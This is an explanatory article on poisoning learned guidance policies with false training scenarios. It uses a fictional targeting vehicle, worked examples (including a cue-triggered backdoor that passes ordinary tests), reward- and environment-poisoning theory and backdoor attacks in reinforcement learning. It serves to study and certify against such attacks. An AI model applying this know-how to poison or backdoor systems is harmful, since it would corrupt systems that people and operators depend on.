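# Poisoning a learned guidance policy with false training scenarios, and the guarantees that could exclude it

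## How a guidance policy learns and where false scenarios enter

Data poisoning means deliberately altering or adding training data to change what a machine-learning model learns. The first known case dates from 2006, when researchers misled a program that learned to recognise computer worms. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists later cases against spam filters, malware detectors, image classifiers and language models. A guidance policy is a function that maps what a vehicle observes to the direction it steers. If engineers let it learn from examples instead of writing its rules by hand, it is open to the same kind of attack, and false examples can teach it to steer towards the wrong object.

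A training scenario is a recorded or simulated situation from which the policy learns, and it is false if it misrepresents the world or the right action. An intruder may plant a false scenario, but a careless annotator or a faulty simulator can also produce one.

### A fictional guided vehicle

Picture an invented vehicle with a camera and a neural network. In every scene the camera picks up several objects, one of which is the designated target. The network gives each object a score, and the vehicle steers towards the highest. Write $x$ for the scene, $\theta$ for the learned parameters (the numbers, here the network's weights, that training sets and that fix what the policy does) and $s_\theta(x,i)$ for the score of object $i$. The policy is then

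$$\pi_\theta(x) = \arg\max_i \, s_\theta(x,i).$$

The margin is the gap between the winning score and the next best. If three objects score 2.0, 1.7 and 0.4, the margin is 0.3. A change in the parameters that moves no score by more than 0.14 does not change the choice, because even if the leader drops by 0.14 and the runner-up rises by 0.14, the gap shrinks by only 0.28. A change that can move every score by 0.16 may change the choice.

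Two ways of setting $\theta$ matter here. In imitation learning a human operator picks the right object in $n$ recorded scenes, and training looks for the parameters that best reproduce those choices $a_1, \dots, a_n$:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, a_i),$$

where the loss $\ell$ is a number that grows as the policy departs from the operator. In reinforcement learning there is no operator to copy. The vehicle tries actions over repeated trials, usually in a simulator, and collects rewards, say 1 for reaching the designated object and 0 for anything else. Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *The Faults in Our π*s*, an early survey of security in this kind of learning, state the goal in its standard form: find the policy with the highest expected return, $R_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$, where $r_t$ is the reward at time $t$ and $\gamma$, a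 number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Either way, training is a procedure $T$ that turns a collection of scenarios $D$ into parameters, $\theta = T(D)$. Replacing $D$ with a collection $D'$ that contains some false scenarios gives parameters $T(D')$, and the policy may then score objects differently. The data are the procedure's only source of information about the world, so it cannot distinguish a planted falsehood from an honest mistake, or either from a true scenario.

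### From recordings to a stored model

Training starts with recordings, which may come from the developer's own trials, a supplier or the open web, including combat footage. Anyone who films, sells or hosts a recording can put a staged or altered scene into the collection, and an employee with write access can do the same once the data has arrived. *AI Data Security* (2025) covers both routes. The US National Security Agency wrote this guidance with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies also note that third-party data may be wrong "either unintentionally or through malicious intent". An unintentional error occurs, for example, if the camera's clock runs half a second behind the position log and fast-moving objects are given their neighbours' identities.

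Recordings seldom cover enough situations, so developers generate more in a simulator, often one made by someone else. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) notes that several common robotics simulators only take in actions and return the next state, while the developer's own code calculates the reward. The supplier of a tainted simulator therefore cannot change the rewards directly, but can still alter what the vehicle appears to see and what its actions appear to do. An honest modeller can cause a similar problem by giving every designated object a crisp surface and every other object a coarse one, because the policy may then learn to pursue crisp surfaces.

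A policy can't learn from a scene until the scene has a label or a reward. Annotators can mark the wrong object deliberately, or by mistake because the written instructions were ambiguous. For rewards, Behzadan and Munir give the example of a driverless car whose reward depends on its GPS-measured distance from a destination. An attacker who spoofs the satellite signal during training corrupts the rewards, and the car can learn to navigate wrongly. For the fictional vehicle, a coding error that rewarded closing in on any object, when the designer meant only the designated one, would be enough to corrupt the rewards. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), a paper on learning from human preferences, distinguishes reward poisoning from action poisoning, in which the attacker changes an action before it takes effect, and from environment poisoning, in which the attacker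 changes how the world responds. In all of these cases, the policy learns false links between actions and their results.

During the training run, the scenarios sit in memory. Behzadan and Munir distinguish injection, which adds invented experiences to that memory, from modification, which changes real ones. Someone with access to the training machine could do either. Someone who maintains a software library used by the training code could tamper with the source code instead. Vassilev and colleagues list such changes, even to the random number generator, among an attacker's possible means. A bug can also corrupt the scenarios by accident, for example when a routine shuffles the scenes but not their labels. Tampering is harder to notice in reinforcement learning. A shift in the distribution of examples is a warning sign when the data set is fixed, but a vehicle that learns by trial keeps changing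 what it sees as it explores, so a shift is only weak evidence of tampering.

A training run ends with a file of parameters. Editing or replacing this file, which the literature calls model poisoning, requires no false scenarios. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) treats data poisoning as the more realistic threat, because the attacker has to influence only the stream of data and not the learning algorithm. That seems right for a developer who trains everything in-house, but less clear for one who starts from another company's network, since the supplier sets the initial parameters directly. NSA and its partners also warn that bad data in such a base model can compromise whatever others build on it. A proof about what training can produce does not cover a file that someone swaps afterwards, or an old version that a technician loads by mistake.

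Retraining comes next, and it may be the widest opening for false scenarios. Vassilev and colleagues concede that poisoning is hard to carry out in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. A system that keeps learning from the data it encounters gives outsiders part of that control. All the cases they document are of this type. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users in 2016 and lasted less than a day. Spammers sent millions of emails to shift Gmail's filter. Someone submitted near-copies of a ransomware family to the VirusTotal scanning service, which led to that family being misclassified.

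An attacker can benefit from adding false data slowly. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment on a detector of abnormal network traffic that its operators retrain regularly. The attacker adds junk traffic and increases the amount by a fixed factor every week. At 5% or 15% growth a week, the share of later attacks that the detector missed rose significantly within a few weeks. Slower growth took many weeks but was harder to spot. A traffic detector differs greatly from a steering policy, but the mechanism requires only a learner that treats its recent data as normal.

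If the fictional vehicle were retrained on field recordings, anyone able to place an object in front of its camera could contribute a scenario. Even without an intruder, if the logging software recorded whichever object the vehicle steered towards as the correct one, every error would become a training example. NSA and its partners therefore ask for renewed verification whenever new data or user feedback enters a model.

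Security research mostly leaves aside false scenarios that arise by accident. Vassilev and colleagues put design and implementation flaws outside the scope of their taxonomy, and Behzadan and Munir separate safety, which is about an agent that learns bad behaviour without an adversary, from security, which presumes one. The separation makes sense for estimating likelihood, since an attacker looks for the most damaging false scenario and a mistake is not chosen for its effect. It makes less sense for guarantees, because a proof that covers every possible set of 50 false scenarios also covers 50 accidental ones. But an accident can falsify many more scenarios than an attack. One inverted sign in the reward code falsifies every scenario at once, which few intruders could hope to do.

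### What an attacker wants and what an attacker can change

Vassilev and colleagues classify data poisoning by its aim. Availability poisoning degrades the model's overall performance. Targeted poisoning changes its output on a small number of chosen cases. Backdoor poisoning makes it misbehave when a particular cue, the trigger, is present.

Some attack aims are much easier to detect in testing than others. Suppose the fictional vehicle picks the designated object in 9,700 of 10,000 test scenes. An attack that spoils another 2,000 scenes lowers accuracy from 97% to 77%, and the developer will notice. A targeted attack that spoils 20 lowers it only to 96.8%, which looks like normal variation between training runs. If the chosen situation does not occur in the test set, accuracy may not change at all, and the same is true of a backdoor whose trigger no tester thought of. In their taxonomy,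 Vassilev and colleagues likewise describe availability attacks as usually detectable through standard performance measures and targeted attacks as "notoriously challenging to defend against".

Huang and colleagues treat general and targeted attacks as two ends of a spectrum, which they illustrate with attacks on a spam filter that learns from word counts. In the general attack, the attacker sends messages containing a whole dictionary, so that after retraining nearly any legitimate email looks like spam. The targeted attack uses only words likely to occur in one particular email that the attacker wants blocked. What Vassilev and colleagues call subpopulation poisoning falls between the two. It affects every case that shares certain features and needs a number of false examples proportional to the size of that group. This intermediate kind is probably the main concern for a guided vehicle,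 because an adversary can hardly know the exact image the camera will record but may well know the kind of place, the weather or the type of object.

To say whether any of these attacks is possible one needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can see and change, and how much of it. The NIST taxonomy builds it from the stage of learning under attack, the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. It lists six capabilities:

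- control over part of the training data
- control over the model's parameters
- control over the inputs the finished model receives
- control over source code
- access to the model's answers to queries
- a restriction rather than a power, the "label limit", under which the attacker can supply examples but not their labels

Under the label limit, an adversary could stage a scene for the fictional vehicle, but only the developer's honest annotators could mark the correct object. Poisoning under this restriction is called clean-label poisoning.

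An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows the data, the architecture and the training settings, to black-box, where the attacker knows almost nothing. White-box attackers are rare in practice, but analysts assume them to see how a system performs in the worst case. Behzadan and Munir also set a budget, which limits how much the attacker can change.

A budget turns the threat model into mathematics. Let $\mathcal{B}_k(D)$ be all the training sets that result from $D$ when somebody inserts, removes or alters at most $k$ scenarios. With 100,000 scenarios and $k=50$ the attacker touches 0.05% of the data. The reachable parameter set

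$$\Theta_k(D) = \{\, T(D') : D' \in \mathcal{B}_k(D) \,\}$$

contains all parameter values that training could produce under such an attack. (If training draws random numbers, $T$ also depends on them, and one must either fix the draw or include every possible one.) A certificate is a proof that a stated behaviour holds for every attack within the threat model. For a single scene $x$ it could read: $\pi_\theta(x)$ is the designated object for all $\theta \in \Theta_k(D)$. Nobody can establish this by training on each $D'$ in turn, because there are far too many, so the proof has to bound the outcome without visiting every case. A proof that succeeds holds against an all-knowing attacker and a blundering colleague alike, but only up to $k$ scenarios, and only if false scenarios were the sole thing that went wrong.

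### Deceiving a sound policy at the moment of use

An adversary can also leave training alone and fool the finished vehicle, which Vassilev and colleagues call evasion. In the notation above, poisoning replaces $\pi_\theta(x)$ with $\pi_{\theta'}(x)$, so the vehicle responds to a genuine scene with the wrong parameters. Evasion keeps the parameters the designer intended but alters the scene or the sensor reading, which gives $\pi_\theta(x')$. Researchers have stuck black and white stickers on road signs to mislead a sign classifier. In earlier work, Behzadan and Munir steered a simulated driverless car off its intended course by rearranging obstacles on the road.

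The same deception can be an attack on training or on use, depending on when it happens. A false satellite signal during use misleads the vehicle for as long as the signal lasts. During training, it can corrupt rewards and so leave an error in the parameters, which every vehicle with a copy of the file then carries. Better sensors or cross-checks between them may stop the deception during use, but they don't correct a policy that has already learned from corrupted rewards. A backdoor involves both stages, since the attacker needs false scenarios in training and the trigger in the scene later. Retraining further blurs the distinction, because a scene that deceived the vehicle during use may later enter its training data.

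Published work on guidance has begun to address attacks, but mainly those that deceive the system during operation. Researchers already train guidance policies by reinforcement learning in simulation, and *Robust Reinforcement Learning-Based Guidance Strategy Against Cyber-Attacks* (Shang and Cai, 2026) includes cyber-attacks in the policy's training. The paper starts from the premise that most existing guidance strategies ignore such attacks and perform much worse when one occurs. In its simulations, the policy still reached manoeuvring targets under a range of attacks. However, these attacks affect guidance commands during operation, and a policy trained to withstand them is still reliable only if nobody has tampered with the simulator.

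## What theory says about redirecting a learned policy

### A calculation with 1,000 scenarios

For a simple enough policy, one can work out by hand how many false scenarios it takes to change the choice of target. Suppose the fictional vehicle describes each object $i$ in a scene $x$ by three numbers, its features $\phi(x,i)$, and computes the score as a weighted sum, $s_\theta(x,i)=\theta\cdot\phi(x,i)$. Training is equally simple. Each of 1,000 scenarios contributes three numbers $c_j$, and the learned parameters are their average:

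$$\theta=\frac{1}{1000}\sum_{j=1}^{1000}c_j .$$

Every honest scenario contributes $(0.6,\,0.2,\,0)$, so $\theta = (0.6,\,0.2,\,0)$. The training code limits each entry of a contribution to between $-1$ and $1$. The right target has features $(1,0,0)$ and scores 0.6. A decoy with features $(0,1,0)$ scores 0.2, so the margin is 0.4.

Now let an intruder replace $m$ scenarios with false ones that each contribute $(-1,1,0)$. Within the limit, nothing pushes harder against the right target and in favour of the decoy. Each replacement lowers the first parameter by 0.0016 and raises the second by 0.0008, so the margin becomes

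$$0.4-0.0024\,m .$$

After 166 replacements it is 0.0016, and the vehicle still picks the right target. The 167th lowers it to $-0.0008$, and the vehicle steers toward the decoy. The intruder had to falsify a sixth of the data, and the result is easy to notice because the vehicle now fails every test scene of this kind.

With a cue, the attack needs fewer false scenarios and is harder to notice. Let the third feature record whether an object carries a certain mark. No honest scenario contains the mark, so the third parameter is 0 without poisoning. The marked decoy has features $(0,1,1)$, and each false scenario now contributes $(-1,1,1)$. Each replacement cuts the right target's margin over the marked decoy by 0.0034, because the mark starts to add to the score. After 118 replacements, the right target scores 0.4112 and the marked decoy 0.4124, so the vehicle picks the decoy. Without the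 mark, the decoy scores only 0.2944. The margin in ordinary scenes is still about 0.117, so the vehicle picks the right target in all of them and passes ordinary tests.

This backdoor shrinks the ordinary margin from 0.4 to 0.117, and a developer who records margins as well as choices might investigate the change. An intruder could avoid shrinking the margin by using contributions of $(0.6,\,0.2,\,1)$, which match the honest ones except for the mark, but would then need 401 replacements.

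All these counts depend on the limit. If the training code accepted entries of any size, one replacement contributing $(-200,\,200,\,0)$ would be enough, because the right target would score 0.3994 and the decoy 0.3998. A wrong unit in a single record could have the same effect by accident. The limit also makes a certificate possible for this example, as discussed in a later section.

### Poisoning as an optimisation problem

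Few real learners simply average their training data. In reinforcement learning, a false reward in one situation also changes the value of every action that leads there, so an attacker has to predict how each change will affect the trained policy. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) formulates this as an optimisation problem that standard software can solve.

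The learner works from a fixed file of $n$ records, each containing a situation $x$, an action $a$, a reward $r$ and the next situation $x'$. It estimates the probability of each next situation, $\hat P(x'\mid x,a)$, and the reward for each action, $\hat R(x,a)$, then computes the policy that would be best if both estimates were correct. The attacker sees the whole file and knows the learner's method, but can change only the rewards.

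The part that scores played in the calculation above now falls to $Q(x,a)$, the total discounted reward the learner expects if it takes action $a$ in situation $x$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. Write $r^0$ for the true rewards and $\pi^\dagger$ for the policy the attacker wants. The attacker looks for the smallest change

$$\min_{r}\ \lVert r-r^0\rVert_\alpha$$

for which the following three conditions hold in every situation $x$:

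$$\hat R(x,a)=\text{average of the rewards recorded for }(x,a),$$

$$Q(x,a)=\hat R(x,a)+\gamma\sum_{x'}\hat P(x'\mid x,a)\,Q\big(x',\pi^\dagger(x')\big),$$

$$Q\big(x,\pi^\dagger(x)\big)\ \ge\ Q(x,a)+\varepsilon\quad\text{for all }a\neq\pi^\dagger(x).$$

The first two conditions reproduce what the learner will do with the altered file. The last requires the attacker's preferred action to score higher than every alternative in every state, by at least $\varepsilon$. The size of the change, which the attacker tries to keep small, depends on $\alpha$. With $\alpha=2$ it is the square root of the summed squares, which tends to spread small changes over many records. With $\alpha=1$ it is the sum of the absolute changes, which tends to concentrate the change in a few records.

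For this learner, the problem has a solution for any policy the attacker wants. The attacker can give every wanted action a reward of $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$ and every other action $-\gamma\varepsilon$. The wanted actions then have a $Q$ of exactly $\varepsilon$ and the rest have 0, regardless of the environment's transition probabilities. This attack would be crude, because it overwrites every reward in the file.

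Ma and colleagues also bound the cost of the best attack. Let $\Delta$ be the largest amount by which a wanted action falls short of its best rival on clean data, plus $\varepsilon$, and let $n_{\min}$ be the smallest number of records for any pair of situation and action. Then

$$\tfrac12(1-\gamma)\,\Delta\,n_{\min}^{1/\alpha}\ \le\ \lVert r-r^0\rVert_\alpha\ \le\ \tfrac12(1+\gamma)\,\Delta\,n^{1/\alpha}.$$

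An attacker therefore needs only small changes to install a policy that is nearly as good as the best one. The lower bound is also of some use to a defender. If the size of an attack is measured as the plain sum of its changes, doubling the honest records for every situation and action doubles the minimum size of the attack. The bounds are loose, however. In the paper's smallest experiment, $\gamma=0.9$, $\Delta=2$ and the file has four records, so the size must lie between 0.1 and 3.8, and the actual value was 2.

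That experiment has two situations, and the learner earns 1 for staying where it is and 0 for moving. The attack swapped the rewards, and the learner moved at every step. In the second experiment, the learner crosses a grid to a goal and loses 10 points for entering certain cells. On clean data it took a long route around those cells, but after the attack it took a shortcut through two of them. The third experiment uses a grid with two goals, where the nearer gives 1 point and the farther gives 2. The learner loses a point with each step, so the nearer goal is the better choice. The poisoned learner went to the farther one. Of the grid experiments, this is the closest to a vehicle picking the wrong target.

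| Experiment | Spread-out attack: size of change (size of clean rewards) | Concentrated attack: rewards changed |
|---|---|---|
| Two situations | 2 (1.41) | not reported |
| Grid, one goal | 2.64 (21.61) | 1 |
| Grid, two goals | 0.38 (11.09) | 12 of 124 |
| Vehicle | 0.73 (112.94) | 10 of 400 |

The one-goal grid shows how a false reward in one place can change behaviour elsewhere. The attack raised the reward for one action at the goal by 3.27 and left the rewards on the way there unchanged. The learner could then keep collecting reward at the goal, so the benefit of arriving early outweighed two penalties of 10. Someone who inspected only the rewards along the short cut would find them all correct.

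The last experiment concerns a linear-quadratic controller, a standard design in control engineering. It assumes that the next state depends linearly on the present state and the applied force, and that the loss is quadratic in both. The best force is then a linear function of the state, $a=Kx+k$, where the matrix $K$ sets how strongly the controller reacts to position and speed and the vector $k$ adds a constant push. The controller can only learn policies that are optimal for some quadratic loss, so the attacker has to pick one of these. Ma and colleagues did so by writing down a loss centred on a different destination.

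The experiment used 400 recorded steps of a simulated vehicle, with a position and a velocity in two dimensions, moving under random forces. A controller trained on the true rewards drove the vehicle to $(0,0)$, while one trained on the altered rewards drove it close to $(0,1)$. The root-mean-square change to the rewards was about 0.04, compared with a root-mean-square reward of about 5.6. The false rewards left $K$ practically unchanged and moved $k$ from almost zero to $(-0.01,\,1.35)$. Only the vehicle's destination changed, so a test of its handling would probably have found nothing wrong.

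Some false rewards are harmless. Ma and colleagues compared their attack with reward shaping, in which developers deliberately change rewards to speed up training. In the two-situation example, shaping altered the rewards by as much as 1, yet the learner still found the original policy and did so faster. The size of a reward error, whether planned or not, is therefore a poor guide to its effect.

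These results assume an attacker who holds the complete file and can predict the learner's estimates exactly. They also don't limit how much the attacker can change any one reward, and such a limit can change the results.

### Changing how the world responds

The supplier of a simulator may control what happens after each action but not the rewards. In *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) analysed these two kinds of control separately, for a learner that maximises its average reward per step, $\rho$.

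The attacker again wants a policy $\pi^\dagger$ to beat every other by at least $\varepsilon$. With 100 situations and two actions in each there are $2^{100}-1$ other policies, far too many to compare. Rakhsha and colleagues proved that it is enough to beat the neighbours of $\pi^\dagger$, policies that differ from it in a single situation, and there are only 100 of those. Write $\pi^\dagger_{x,a}$ for the neighbour that takes action $a$ in situation $x$, and $\mu(x)$ for the share of its time that this neighbour spends in $x$. The quantity that governs the attack is

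$$\chi_\varepsilon(x,a)=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{\rho(\pi^\dagger_{x,a})-\rho(\pi^\dagger)+\varepsilon}{\mu(x)}\right\}.$$

Lowering the reward for $a$ in $x$ by this amount makes the neighbour earn $\varepsilon$ less per step than the wanted policy. For example, if the neighbour originally earns 0.1 more per step, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, and the neighbour spends a quarter of its time in $x$, the reward has to fall by $0.2/0.25=0.8$. A rarely visited situation, where $\mu(x)$ is small, needs a larger change because a reward there counts for less in the average. An attacker who can alter rewards freely can make this change for every rival action, so reward poisoning always has a solution here too.

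An attacker who controls only the world's response has to make rival actions lead somewhere bad. The construction in the proof picks the situation with the lowest future reward and makes each rival action more likely to end there. Success is certain if, for every rival action that needs changing,

$$R\big(x,\pi^\dagger(x)\big)+B(x)-R(x,a)-V_{\min}-\delta\,(V_{\max}-V_{\min})\ \ge\ \varepsilon\,(1+D).$$

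Here $R$ is the immediate reward, $B(x)$ is the wanted policy's expected future value after acting in $x$, and $V_{\min}$ and $V_{\max}$ are the values of the worst and best situations. The left side is the advantage the wanted action would have if its rival led straight to the worst situation. The term with $\delta$ accounts for the attacker not being allowed to reduce the probability of any truly possible outcome to zero. On the right, $D$ is the longest expected time the wanted policy needs to get from one situation to another.

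If all situations give nearly the same reward, no destination is bad enough to deter the learner, and an attack on the world's response can fail. Rakhsha and colleagues saw this in a simulated chain of four situations, where the attacker wanted the learner always to go right. Reward attacks succeeded at every margin they tried, up to 1, while attacks on the world's response had no solution once the margin exceeded 0.85. With 100 situations, the reward attack took less than a second to compute and the other took under three minutes.

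For the fictional vehicle, this is only slightly reassuring. Corrupting the simulator gives an attacker less power than corrupting the reward function, but because the vehicle earns 1 for the designated object and 0 for everything else, its training environment contains outcomes that earn nothing, and a corrupted simulator can send it to them.

The same paper treats a learner that improves while it acts, with an attacker who falsifies the feedback step by step. The analysis assumes only that the learner's regret, the reward it loses compared with always following the best policy, grows more slowly than the number of steps $N$. The attacker feeds it experience from an altered world in which $\pi^\dagger$ is best. The expected number of steps on which the learner departs from $\pi^\dagger$ is then at most

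$$\frac{\mu_{\max}}{\varepsilon}\Big(\mathbb{E}[\text{regret}]+2\max_x\lvert V(x)\rvert\Big),$$

where $V$ is the value of each situation under the wanted policy and $\mu_{\max}$ is the largest share of time that any neighbour spends in the situation where it differs. Each departure costs the learner something in the altered world, so a learner that loses little must depart rarely. An attacker who falsifies only the results of unwanted actions therefore has less and less to do as training goes on. In simulations with a standard learning algorithm, the average cost of such an attack fell towards zero, as predicted. An uncomfortable consequence is that a more efficient learner is cheaper to mislead.

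The attacker in these simulations did not use the learner's algorithm but knew the true environment. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and Devidze, 2020) later extended the analysis to attackers who can change both rewards and responses in the same attack.

### Influence through another agent's behaviour

An outsider who cannot change the rewards or the simulator may still share the learner's training environment. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who controls a second agent and changes only how that agent behaves during training. The data accurately record what happened, but they are false in the sense that matters here because they misrepresent how the second agent will behave later.

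A small example from the paper shows the difference. The second agent plays $a$ or $b$. The learner earns 1 if it plays the same action, 0 if it plays the opposite and some amount $r$ between 0 and 1 if it does nothing. Normally the second agent always plays $a$, so the learner does best by playing $a$. The attacker wants the learner to do nothing. If the second agent plays $a$ with probability $p$, the learner can earn $\max(p,1-p)$ on average by playing the more likely action, which is at least 0.5. Doing nothing can therefore beat this by $\varepsilon$ only if $r\ge 0.5+\varepsilon$, and at the smallest such $r$ the second agent has to play $a$ and $b$ with equal probability. If $r$ is 0.3, the attacker can't succeed whatever the second agent does. An attacker with access to the rewards could instead raise $r$ above 1.

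Deciding whether such an attack exists is NP-hard, so no efficient method can settle every case unless P = NP. By contrast, attacks that change rewards and responses together always have a solution. The hardness hinders the defender as well as the attacker, because a developer has no efficient general way to show that a training ground is safe. But it applies to the worst case. Mohammadi and colleagues found an efficient solution when the second agent affects the learner's rewards but not its next situation, provided that the policy the attacker wants keeps visiting every situation.

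The paper's experiments suggest that attacks can be found in many particular cases. In a navigation task with nine situations, the learner did well by matching the second agent's moves. The second agent normally went left, and the attacker wanted the learner to go right everywhere. In an inventory task, the learner ordered stock while the attacker controlled demand. A search that changed the second agent's behaviour in small steps found attacks in both tasks, at lower cost than simpler methods. The cost rose as the attacker's control over the second agent weakened, and below some level of control the search found no attack. The cost also rose when the attack had to allow for a learner that settles for a less than optimal policy, because the attacker's target policy then has to outperform the alternatives by a larger margin.

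Two further tasks used neural networks for both agents. The learner earned reward for being close to a goal, and the attacker wanted it to stop at a certain distance. With enough weight on success, the trained attackers brought the learner closer to that behaviour than hand-written ones did. These tasks come with no proof that an attack exists or that the method would find it.

Attacks through another agent matter for a guided vehicle because they require no access to the developer's systems. If the vehicle retrains on field recordings, other vehicles and people in view can influence what it learns by how they move.

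### When reward poisoning is possible

An attacker with unlimited control over separate rewards can install any policy, but one with narrower powers sometimes can't. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for a class of problems between these extremes, called linear Markov decision processes. As in the opening calculation, features $\phi(x,a)$ with $d$ entries describe each action in each situation. The reward at step $h$ is a weighted sum $\phi(x,a)\cdot\theta_h$, and the probabilities of what happens next are linear in the same features, so $Q$ is too.

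The learner goes through $N$ episodes, and its regret grows more slowly than $N$. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call a problem attackable for a wanted policy $\pi^\dagger$ if an attacker can make any such learner follow $\pi^\dagger$ in all but a vanishing share of episodes, at a total cost that also grows more slowly than $N$. The cost is the sum of all changes to the rewards. To test for this, one looks for false reward weights $\theta^\dagger_h$ that give the wanted policy the largest possible margin:

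$$\varepsilon^*=\max_{\varepsilon,\ \theta^\dagger}\ \varepsilon$$

subject to

$$Q_{\theta^\dagger}\big(x,\pi^\dagger(x)\big)\ \ge\ Q_{\theta^\dagger}(x,a)+\varepsilon\quad\text{for all }a\ne\pi^\dagger(x),$$

$$\phi\big(x,\pi^\dagger(x)\big)\cdot\theta^\dagger_h=\phi\big(x,\pi^\dagger(x)\big)\cdot\theta_h,\qquad \lVert\theta^\dagger_h\rVert_2\le\sqrt d,$$

at every step $h$ and in every situation $x$ that the wanted policy reaches. The equation leaves the rewards of wanted actions as they are, so the attacker pays nothing while the learner does as intended. The last condition keeps the false weights within the range allowed for true ones. The theorem is that the problem is attackable if and only if $\varepsilon^*>0$.

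One direction follows from the argument Rakhsha and colleagues used. If $\varepsilon^*$ is positive, the attacker falsifies rewards only when the learner strays from the wanted actions, which happens less and less often. For the other direction, suppose that an attack succeeded with little falsification although $\varepsilon^*$ was negative. The learner would visit the wanted actions repeatedly and estimate their values well. One could then use those estimates to construct false weights with a margin of at least zero, which contradicts the assumption that $\varepsilon^*$ is negative.

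Features that actions share protect some problems from attack. The vehicle with parameters $(0.6,\,0.2,\,0)$ provides an example if its scores are treated as rewards and each episode consists of one choice. Two objects have features $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, and the attacker wants the vehicle to choose a third with features $(0.5,\,0.5,\,0)$. For any weights, the third object's reward is the average of the other two, so it can't exceed both. The best the attacker can do is a three-way tie, so $\varepsilon^*=0$ and the problem counts as safe. Adding a mark to the third object changes its features to $(0.5,\,0.5,\,1)$, which gives the attacker a feature that the other objects lack. False weights of $(0.1,\,0.1,\,0.3)$ then keep the third object's reward at 0.4 and reduce the others to 0.1, so the problem is no longer safe.

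The general condition agrees with earlier results in special cases. With one step per episode it reduces to a known criterion for linear bandits, which are problems of repeated choice without consequences for later situations. If every pair of situation and action has a feature of its own, the attacker can change each reward separately. Safety then depends on a ceiling. For an attacker who may move each reward by at most $\Delta$, the margin becomes

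$$\varepsilon^*=\frac{2}{1+\gamma}\,(\Delta-\Delta_3),$$

where $\Delta_3$ is a threshold that depends on the problem, and attacks below the threshold fail. This $\Delta$ is a limit on the attacker, unlike the shortfall that Ma and colleagues denote by the same letter. They found every policy reachable because their attacker faced no ceiling.

In these results, "safe" covers only reward tampering aimed at one target policy. A developer would have to repeat the test for each wrong target that matters, and an attacker may settle for a policy close to the original target. "Safe" also means only that the tampering needed for an attack grows in proportion to the number of episodes, and an intruder who controls the reward channel may be willing to do that much. The impossibility proof for negative $\varepsilon^*$ shows that one standard learner resists attacks that use less tampering. This is enough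 to show that the problem is not attackable as defined, but it does not by itself establish that every other learner resists.

The test as stated requires full knowledge of the problem. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also analysed an attacker who has to estimate the problem from observation. Under further conditions, including a particular type of learner, the attacker's total tampering grows no faster than about $N^{3/4}$, where $N$ is the number of episodes, so it still grows more slowly than $N$. Failing to find an attack from these estimates proves little, because a different method or more data might yield one.

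### From linear features to neural policies

A neural network is not linear in its inputs, but its final layer is often linear in the features that the earlier layers compute. If a developer takes the earlier layers from a finished network, freezes them and trains only the last one, the features stay fixed and the linear analysis can be applied to them. False scenarios that can also alter the earlier layers can change the features. The object whose features were an average of two other objects' features may then acquire a feature of its own during training, and a test based on the old features would no longer apply.

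Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested their condition on three simulated control tasks: a car that must climb a hill, a two-legged running robot and a pendulum. They used a neural method to learn features in which each task was approximately linear, computed $\varepsilon^*$ from those features, and then ran the attacks. For each task, they collected 100 learned versions that the condition classed as vulnerable and 100 that it classed as robust, and allowed up to 20,000 episodes per version.

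| Task | Vulnerable versions: attacker reached the goal | Robust versions: attacker failed |
|---|---|---|
| Running robot | 100% | 91% |
| Car on a hill | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |

The condition predicted well, but its main error was the more serious one for safety. Versions it classed as vulnerable almost always were, while between 7% and 12% of those it classed as robust did not resist by this measure. The same task also came out as vulnerable in some runs and robust in others, because the neural method learned different features each time. The result therefore applies to a set of learned features, not to the task, and a developer who retrains would need to test the condition again. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues caution that there may be no guarantee for the original, non-linear environment.

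The other results also carry over only partly. Rakhsha and colleagues assume a finite number of situations and leave large and continuous environments to future work. Their bound on departures also needs a proven limit on regret, which developers of neural policies seldom have. Without these assumptions, an attacker is no longer guaranteed to succeed with a known amount of tampering. The defender loses more, because a proof that no attack can succeed with little tampering has to cover everything that training might do. An attacker needs only one attack that works and can look for it by trial and error, as researchers have done with neural policies in simulated tasks.

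## Controlled poisoning experiments in simulated tasks

### Making the wrong action look best

In a typical experiment, researchers train neural networks to play a video game or drive a simulated car, some on clean data and some on data they have partly falsified. They then test the networks with and without a particular cue in view. The attack has worked if a poisoned network takes the wrong action the researchers chose when the cue is present and otherwise performs about as well as a clean one.

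Nearly all these attacks rest on one principle. Ma and colleagues made the wanted action look best in every situation, whereas a backdoor attack does so only in the few that contain the cue. Write $\tilde x$ for a situation $x$ with the cue added and $a^\dagger$ for the wrong action. The false data have to produce

$$Q(\tilde x,a^\dagger)>Q(\tilde x,a)\quad\text{for all }a\neq a^\dagger$$

while leaving $Q(x,a)$ nearly unchanged in ordinary situations. Honest data do little to correct the error, because the cue never occurs in them. The learner does not malfunction either. It picks the action with the highest expected reward, as its designers intended, but the false data have changed which action that is.

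### Four attacks from 2019 to 2024

Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, presented what they believed to be the first backdoor attack on neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. Their experiments used six Atari games and two kinds of attacker. The stronger attacker represents a contractor who runs the training and can change the agent's observations, actions and rewards. The weaker one represents someone who supplies a tampered training environment and can change only observations and rewards.

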